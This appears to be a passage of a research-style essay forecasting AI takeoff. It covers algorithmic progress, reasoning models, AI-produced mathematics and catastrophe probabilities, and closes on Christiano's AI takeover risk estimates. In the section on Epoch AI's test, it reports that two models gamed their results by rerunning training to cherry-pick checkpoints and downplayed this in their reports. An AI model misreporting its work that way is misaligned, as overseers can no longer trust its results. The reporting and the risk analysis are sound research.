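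Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 131 days, and at that pace ten years of progress would be a 250-million-fold increase. A jump of two years, the smallest that Greenblatt considered, would be a 48-fold increase, enough to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than a week of full-time work. AI could therefore jump far enough to be dangerous without qualifying for AI Impacts' list.

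### How fast algorithms have improved

Algorithmic efficiency allows a more direct test, because a major insight should sharply reduce the computation needed to get the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues analysed 230 language models and estimated that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

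"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer made training about seven times as efficient. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, or about a fifth of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. The paper found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared. On this evidence, algorithms improved fairly steadily, and even the transformer, the most famous insight of the period, was a modest step.

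Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed. Individually, most of the improvements since 2017 raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, but all the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older network design.

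They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

A correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised using most additional computation for larger models rather than more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion.

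Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the largest scales of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers accounts for 8.5 of the doublings, the Chinchilla correction accounts for 1.9, and all the other improvements they could count account for 1.4. They conclude that progress looks "more punctuated" than the smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of design.

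The extrapolation is the weakest part of this result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the conclusions about 2023 rely on extending a trend line by at least five orders of magnitude. A small error in the line's slope changes the answer a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, and that a 6.5-fold gain remains unexplained.

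### Why the same history can look smooth and lumpy

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, companies can get more out of it every year without discovering anything. Suppose the new algorithm's advantage over the old one is proportional to C^a, where C is the computation used for training and a is a constant. If C grows g-fold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of

$$g^{a}$$

every year. Computation for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and with a at 0.35 this gives 1.64, or a gain of 64% a year.

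Gundlach and colleagues report almost exactly this pace, 63% a year, when they compare modern transformers with LSTMs. The same models had a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so that comparison showed no progress. The first comparison looks like a smooth exponential when plotted, but the discoveries behind it were one large change and a few small ones.

If growth in computation slowed to 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov projects for the period after 2028, the same formula would give progress of only 12% a year. If computation stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. This dependence on computation weakens the case for a software explosion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* more cautiously treats the finding as weak evidence against projecting past progress forward.

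Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Ho finds this persuasive. He notes that a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data could explain more of it, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. In an early demonstration, this preserved 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the training computation.

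Recent estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI ability falls. Ho's estimate includes the training that follows after a model has learned to imitate text. Cunningham and colleagues measure only the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

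| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from known improvements | 2.1-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | about 2.5-fold |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
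| MIRI | Matching abilities that already exist | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

The higher figures could be right even without new network designs, because better data and training models to imitate stronger ones could account for them. None of the figures measures how many separate discoveries were involved.

### Byrnes's interpretation and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes draws on this evidence to estimate that refinements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or only about 30% a year. He puts other improvements into separate categories. Some let models handle much longer texts, some fit a program to particular chips, and some improve the data. Others, such as reinforcement learning, add abilities in ways that he thinks a single efficiency figure doesn't capture.

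Byrnes applied this breakdown to nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips, and 8 from better data. He chose plausible numbers that multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

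Dario Amodei described a faster pace in 2025. He wrote that AI companies regularly find efficiency improvements of about 20%, sometimes twofold ones, and occasionally tenfold ones. He guessed that together they came to about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore the performance that a larger cluster of chips had lost. Even if Amodei is right, a tenfold improvement would equal only about 20 months of progress at that pace.

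Several readers thought Byrnes had underestimated the small improvements. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that the reader considered worth a factor of two. Gundlach's team replied that their paper covered only 2012 to mid-2023 and that they considered many of the later techniques important. Byrnes first estimated the gain at three- to fivefold, then raised his estimate to tenfold after such comments.

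Another reader objected to Byrnes leaving reinforcement learning out of his low figure, since a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. The omission matters for the question of jumps because reinforcement learning is the most important recent change in how companies train AI. A third reader pointed out that small experiments could miss improvements that only help at large scale.

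Byrnes takes his low figure as support for a sudden takeoff. He also quotes Christiano's 2018 guess that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers and data of 2017, could have nearly matched the best AI of 2017 in about three years, which is only about 60 person-years of work. Both men think AI's progress was largely limited by hardware and data, but Christiano infers that progress will stay gradual because hardware and data improve gradually.

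### The transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but it first had a large effect on the public more than five years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In between, developers trained ever larger transformers, each noticeably better than the last.

How big a jump the transformer was depends on what one compares it with. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scales of 2017. The improvements they group as "everything else" gave a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or 9% a year, and at that pace a 77-fold gain would take 50 years. But developers were also using 4.1 times as much computation each year, and at that rate they could have made up a 77-fold disadvantage in about three years by spending more.

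The transformer was therefore a large jump in algorithmic efficiency but a much smaller one in what AI could do. Even the three-year estimate is probably too high, because the modern transformer includes improvements made after 2017. The case supports Byrnes's belief that one idea can matter more than hundreds of refinements, and also Greenblatt's expectation that a new method will take years, and a lot of computing power, to reach its full effect.

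Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in a small experiment but prove transformative at large scale, so researchers can overlook it or abandon an idea that would have worked with more computation. This makes it more plausible that an important idea is already in print and nobody has recognized it. But a company with huge clusters would be more likely to discover its value than a team with ten chips.

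### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it by rewarding correct answers. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on its own worked solutions that led to the right answer. OpenAI released the first commercial reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, about two and a half years later, in September 2024.

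Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models broke the trend in AI progress. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. For three of the measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, the best predictor overall was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

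Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning and has risen by 14 a year among reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models started at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for models without reasoning was at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' method of measuring the jump gives nearly the same answer. The record in June 2024 was 130.0, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 less than three months later. That is about a year of progress in a quarter of a year, or a jump of roughly ten months. Individual models' scores are uncertain by several points, so the true jump could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a year.

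The faster pace soon added more than the initial jump. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of almost three years at the old rate. Less than five of those points came from the jump. This case fits well with Grace's observation that jumps tend to accompany a new rate of progress.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored higher than both models OpenAI had released four months earlier. A company has little time to pull ahead after a jump if competitors can copy it within months.

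METR's figures show a similar acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the test can no longer show clearly whether the best models are on trend.

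The start of the acceleration is hard to date exactly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places it in April 2024 on the index and in October 2024 on METR's measure. The earlier date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. There were several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. A comment under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that training data also became cleaner.

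Reasoning models are thus only partly an insight, if an insight means getting more from the same computation and data. Some of their progress came from using computation in a new way, and growth from that source can end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow much faster than those budgets.

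The fourth measure in Epoch AI's analysis, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. The index has little data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model. The acceleration may therefore be weaker for work that is harder to check.

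### A base rate for AI

Robust jumps of at least ten years' progress have historically been rare. AI Impacts found 20 of them, 14 of which were large, so Grace's rate of 0.1% a year for large jumps implies about 0.14% a year for all robust jumps of at least ten years. At that rate, the chance of such a jump in some measure of AI over the 74 years to 2100 is 10%. If the true rate is closer to a quarter of that, as the wider sample of 50 technologies suggests, the chance is about 3%.

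Smaller jumps are more common. The transformer and reasoning models are two candidates in the 14 years since AlexNet, and they advanced progress by between nine months and three years. That is one jump every seven years, or about a 13% chance in any given year. With so few cases, a true figure anywhere between 2% and 50% would not be surprising. The estimate also depends on which cases are counted, and counting only famous successes inflates it.

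Neither rate applies directly to a method that nobody has invented. At least six of the ten events on AI Impacts' list involved a new kind of technology overtaking an old one, as when telegraphs and planes overtook ships. Most years in the record contain no such event, which keeps the average low. A forecaster who expects a new kind of AI should therefore multiply the chance that it arrives by the chance that it then causes a jump. For example, a 50% chance of a new method by 2050 and a 20% chance that it causes a jump would give a 10% chance of a jump, far above the 1% to 3% that the historical rates imply for the same period.

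The second of those chances is hard to estimate from the record. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of deaths from syphilis, and optical fibre caused none in the capacity of communication lines. AI Impacts didn't count how many new kinds of technology arrived without a jump, so nobody can calculate how often they cause one.

The size of the jump would also depend on what people expected from the old method. A new method that reached superintelligence in 2030 would be a jump of two years if language models were on course to get there in 2032, but a jump of thirty years if they were on course to get there in 2060. People who disagree about language models will therefore disagree about whether Byrnes's scenario is historically unusual, even if they agree about every past case.

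The delay between a method's first success and its large effect is easier to compare. It was 16 years for airplanes (measured to the Atlantic crossing), more than five for the transformer, and about two and a half for reasoning models. Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of his new method becoming impressive. Only the ceramic superconductors were clearly that fast, and laboratories could make and test a new ceramic within days. Developers of a brain-like AI could also test ideas quickly if each training run needed only ten chips and two weeks. If training needed the world's largest clusters, the transformer's delay would be the better guide.

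## Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

Most forecasts that depend on a missing insight assume that people will find it. If AI can find it, the yearly chance of a breakthrough will rise as companies use more AI systems for research.

Suppose human researchers have a constant 1% chance of finding the missing idea each year from 2027, or 9.6% by the end of 2036. If AI only makes them work twice as fast, the yearly chance is at most 2% and the total by the end of 2036 is 18%. Suppose instead that AI doesn't speed them up but searches for the idea alongside them. In 2027 it contributes a tenth as much to the search as all human researchers combined, and its contribution doubles every year. The yearly chance is then 1.8% in 2030, 7% in 2033 and 41% in 2036, and the total by the end of 2036 is 68%.

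If AI supplies ideas on that scale, a missing insight and self-improving research are no longer competing explanations of a takeoff. Companies would automate research first, and those systems would then find the learning method that Byrnes thinks is missing. The jump he describes could still happen, but more likely inside a large company than in a small team. If AI can't find such ideas, automated research will improve language models as far as they can go, and when the next method arrives will depend on human researchers.

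Byrnes expects people to find the missing ideas. He thinks language models will remain research tools, much as programming software is today, because they can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas.

### Small steps and rare ideas

Ord described a similar limit when Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2026. He distinguished hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes to the current design and keep whatever works better, from rare creative ideas. His examples of rare ideas include connectionism (the proposal that intelligence can come from networks of simple connected units) and the proposal that intelligence is a form of compression. He thought current models might be able to do hill climbing but hadn't yet shown that they could produce ideas like these.

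Ord doesn't know whether hill climbing is enough for AI research. If it is, he thinks AI's abilities could grow explosively, and he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Ord used mathematics to explain the difference. AI had recently disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Ord was impressed that it did so by connecting two areas that mathematicians hadn't known were related. But mathematicians also have to decide which of infinitely many true statements are worth proving, and sometimes they invent a theory that lets people ask new questions. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could ask precisely how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said AI hadn't shown any ability to invent such a theory. Wiblin expected it to do so soon, and Ord agreed that it might.

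According to Ord, mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, until calculators did it for them, and since about 1980 software has taken over most routine algebra. If inventing theories takes a tenth of a mathematician's time and AI does everything else instantly, the mathematician becomes at most ten times as productive. The gain would be smaller if Tsvi is right that having more time doesn't produce many more important ideas.

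### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, three months after the interview, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and listed solutions to special cases for another 27%.

The results also included solutions to some of the best-known open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four.

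The AI results don't seem to come mainly from finding counterexamples, which might not require new ideas. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and patient searching can sometimes find one. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's release (78 of 372).

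Some of the proofs contain new constructions. The best example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and her first reaction, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), was that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, and she said this was neither of the two that specialists would have expected. She also found the paper horribly written, and she still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist.

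Other proofs mostly combine known ideas in ways that nobody had tried. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer comments on OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as possible. He found that they used a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and two papers that rely on it. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Similarly, a celebrated paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, introduces a new tool but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

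These results go beyond hill climbing, since a small change to an earlier attempt would not have produced the new code. But because people had posed the problems and the AI only had to settle them, the results do not meet Ord's standard. It is too early to apply Tsvi's standard, which is whether mathematicians adopt a new concept. Hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when Aaronson wrote, the day after the release.

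The release also bears on Byrnes's claim that language models can't build new ideas on new ideas. One paper settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the one on the zeta function. A few layers of results are very little compared with a whole science, and Byrnes was talking about progress that continues for thousands of years. He also thinks lasting progress requires a model to keep updating its weights. But these models could build on earlier discoveries by reading them, and human scientists also pass on most of what they find in writing.

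### What the Riemann hypothesis does to Byrnes's argument

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. In 2025, Byrnes had cited the hypothesis in reply to people who thought somebody would already have found a better method than language models if one existed. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1859 without settling it, so a long failure didn't show that there was nothing to find.

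The proof confirms that point. A solution did exist, and generations of experts missed it.

But the proof weakens Byrnes's case that language models won't find the missing algorithm. Models that he regards as tools helped to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. How long human researchers have failed to find an idea is therefore a worse guide than it used to be to how much longer it will take to find. Some readers of Byrnes's essay expected a long wait because neuroscientists have failed for decades to find the cortex's learning algorithm, but that is a weaker reason if AI helps with the search.

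Byrnes could reply that the Riemann hypothesis can be stated precisely in one line, while nobody can yet describe the algorithm he is looking for as precisely. He could add that Alpöge took part in the work, so the proof is consistent with AI being a powerful tool for experts. He would concede a good deal with the second reply, because a tool that helps experts solve problems this hard would also raise the chance that they find a new learning method.

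### Tests of AI on AI research

AI has done much worse when asked to invent learning methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a recent human discovery without having seen it. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and told each to develop a new one that worked better. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, write the programs, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

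On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, although their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

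The models also had trouble implementing a known idea. While Epoch AI was finishing its analysis, two newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and also fell short.

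The test was demanding because Epoch AI chose a discovery that had already succeeded, and most human research projects don't produce one. A human team with the same instructions and the same 3,000 hours might also have failed. The test also covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, SDPO improves on the way developers already train language models, which makes it much closer to hill climbing than to connectionism. If AI can't yet make a step of that size on its own, it is probably not close to inventing a new paradigm on its own.

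In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result with a different design, as summarized in the post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They wanted to avoid tasks that a computer can grade, because much of AI research doesn't allow that. They gave AI agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

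The agents finished the engineering but failed in the part of the work that requires deciding which experiments would answer the question and what their results mean. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question.

### Why proofs are easier to check than learning methods

AI can do well in mathematics even if most of its attempts fail. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failure cost about as much, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 per publishable result. This approach works only if someone can cheaply separate the successes from the failures.

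In mathematics, a computer can do most of the sorting of valid arguments from invalid ones. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program such as Lean can check each one mechanically. Writing proofs in this form used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and in the process found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

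About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is much less work than reading the proof. For the 199-page paper on the zeta function, the statement is nine lines long.

No program can check a new learning method in this way. Someone has to train a model with it, and the score varies by chance from run to run. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs with a useless method will beat the true average by about 1.5 points, which could easily pass for a discovery. To find out whether a gain is real, researchers have to repeat the experiment, compare the method fairly with older ones and check whether the gain survives at larger scale.

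If AI succeeded at inventing learning methods 9% of the time, a company would need about 11 projects the size of Epoch AI's for each success, or about 33,000 chip-hours in total. A large company could easily afford that. Picking out the one real discovery from 11 reports that all claim success would be harder, since both models in Epoch AI's test reported their failures as successes.

In mathematics, a proof of any improvement also counts as a success, even if the improvement isn't useful, whereas a learning method is valuable only if it works well in practice. The October release included faster algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. They broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but the speedup is so tiny that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the Fourier algorithm soon.

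Byrnes's estimates suggest that running experiments might not be the main obstacle to finding his algorithm. He thinks developers would need about ten chips for two weeks to train a human-level AI with it, or 3,360 chip-hours, which is slightly more than Epoch AI gave each model. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could run thousands of such experiments at once and have AI propose the designs.

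The AI would still need a way to recognize a promising design. Byrnes expects early versions of a brain-like AI to perform far worse than language models, so an automated researcher that kept only designs that raised the score would discard the right idea. Developers could choose a different score, such as how much a system learns from a small amount of experience, but someone would first have to decide that this was the right thing to measure, which is close to what Ord means by asking a new question.

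### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies describe a much larger role for AI than the public tests suggest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

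According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in June that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

The percentage is a poor measure of who supplies the ideas. If AI makes 950 of a project's thousand decisions, the remaining 50 may include the one that started the project. Anthropic's description of what Claude can do also closely matches Ord's distinction, because it covers the work between paradigm shifts but not the shifts themselves. A company has little reason to understate what its product can do, so this omission is fairly good evidence that AI was not yet supplying major new ideas in June.

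METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is more informative than either company's account because it comes from an outside investigation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

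Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest. Outsiders also can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could speed up competitors. Some of the removed evidence may concern new methods, but outsiders can't tell whether AI or people thought of them.

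Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

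That extrapolation doesn't require AI to have rare ideas if small steps are enough to reach superintelligence. AI could double the pace of research by writing programs, running experiments and finding errors while people still choose the methods. This would fit both METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test, in which the models worked without human direction. But if superintelligence needs a new learning method, doubling the pace of work on language models could shorten the wait for it by much less than half.

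A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely AI is to supply the ideas itself. One forecaster might think that people alone would have a 1% chance of making the breakthrough each year, and that there is a one-in-four chance that AI joins the search on the scale described earlier, with its contribution doubling every year. Otherwise, they expect AI only to double the pace of human work. These estimates imply a 31% chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2036, and more than half of that comes from the one-in-four case.

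## Catastrophe soon or late in the century: what each view implies

Powerful AI might arrive without causing a catastrophe, so a forecast of when it arrives isn't yet a forecast of when disaster strikes. The danger may depend on whether AI arrives suddenly or gradually, and on how much time people have had to prepare. To find the chance of catastrophe in a given period, a forecaster multiplies the probability that AI first arrives by each route in that period by the chance that such an arrival ends badly, and then adds the results:

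$$C_p = A_{g,p}\,q_{g,p} + A_{s,p}\,q_{s,p}$$

Here p is the period, A is the probability that AI arrives, and q is the chance of catastrophe if it does. g stands for gradual progress and s for sudden insight.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose gradual progress has a 6% chance of producing transformative AI in each year from 2027 to 2036, if it hasn't arrived yet, and a 2% chance in each year after that. A sudden insight has a 1% chance of producing it in each year from 2027 on. Suppose also that 10% of gradual arrivals and 40% of sudden ones lead to catastrophe, and that there is no further risk if the first arrival is safe.

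Together, the two routes have a 7% chance of producing AI each year until 2036. The chance that AI hasn't arrived after ten years is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, so the chance that it has is 52%. Gradual progress accounts for six sevenths of this 52% and sudden insight for one seventh. With a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI comes from gradual progress and 40% if it comes from sudden insight, the two routes contribute 4.42% and 2.95%, or a 7.4% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036. The table continues the calculation to 2100.

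| Period | Gradual arrival | Sudden arrival | Catastrophe after gradual arrival | Catastrophe after sudden arrival | All catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2036 | 44.2% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| 2037 to 2050 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 16.5% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Whole period | 71.9% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 8.5% | 15.7% |

Before 2037, sudden insight causes 14% of arrivals but 40% of catastrophes. After 2036, when gradual progress has slowed, it causes a third of arrivals and two thirds of catastrophes. A forecaster who thinks insight is the less likely route could therefore still consider it the larger danger over the century.

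The risk per year is about seven times as high in the first decade as after 2050. But the period after 2050 is five times as long, so it still contributes almost a third of the total risk.

If AI hasn't arrived by January 2037, the chance of catastrophe between then and 2100 is 17.2%, slightly higher than today's estimate of 15.7% for the whole period to 2100. The world would have got through ten dangerous years, but it would also have lost its best chance of a gradual arrival, which is safer in this example.

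### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | 2027 to 2036 | 2037 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 15.7% |
| Sudden insight has a 3% chance each year | 12.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 22.7% |
| Gradual progress has a 12% chance each year until 2036 | 9.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
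| Gradual progress stays at 6% after 2036 | 7.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Catastrophe follows 10% of sudden arrivals | 5.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Catastrophe follows 90% of sudden arrivals | 11.1% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 26.3% |
| Danger of both routes halves every 20 years | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Danger of the gradual route alone halves every 20 years | 6.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 13.4% |

Tripling the chance of an insight greatly raises the risk of catastrophe before 2051 but leaves the late-century risk at 4.9%. Arrivals after 2050 would be more dangerous on average but less likely, because AI would more often have arrived already.

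Doubling the chance of gradual progress until 2036 raises the risk in that decade but lowers it for the century, because each gradual takeoff replaces a possible later sudden one that would have been four times as dangerous. This assumes that no second takeoff can follow the first. If a world could survive a gradual takeoff and then face a sudden one, faster progress would offer less protection.

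Preparation affects the timing most. If the danger of each arrival halves every 20 years, perhaps because researchers learn to control AI and governments learn to regulate it, the total risk falls to 9.7%, and two thirds of that risk comes before 2037. If preparation only helps with gradual arrivals, because nobody can prepare for a method that doesn't exist yet, the total risk falls only to 13.4%, and sudden insight accounts for 63% of it.

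Extra time doesn't guarantee better preparation. In his essay on broad timelines, published by Forethought, Toby Ord describes how the world might look if transformative AI arrives in 2035. China might lead in chips or have invaded Taiwan. People who had warned about AI for years might have lost their influence because nothing had happened. A late jump could also be more abrupt, since a new method would have more computers to run on from the first day. A forecaster who gives these possibilities enough weight should treat later arrivals as more dangerous.

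### What individual forecasters expect

The most alarming recent forecast comes from Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems with goals of their own would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and a person would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone survived.

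He said the risk is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower because governments might slow development down. A few days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

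According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. His reasons for the estimate included METR's report on Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Dividing Christiano's probability of takeover by his probability of superintelligence gives a rough idea of how dangerous he thinks an early arrival would be. If superintelligence within a year has a one-in-three chance at full speed, and takeover within a year has a chance of more than 10%, then takeover follows more than 30% of such arrivals, assuming that only superintelligence could take over. This is closer to the worked example's 40% for sudden arrivals than to its 10% for gradual ones. Christiano expects continuous progress, but a continuous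 takeoff this steep would leave little time to react.

He also said that much of the three-year risk lies beyond the next 6 to 12 months. For example, if the first-year risk at full speed is 15%, a three-year total of 50% implies a 41% chance of takeover in the following two years, given none in the first. That is about 23% a year, so his hazard rate rises.

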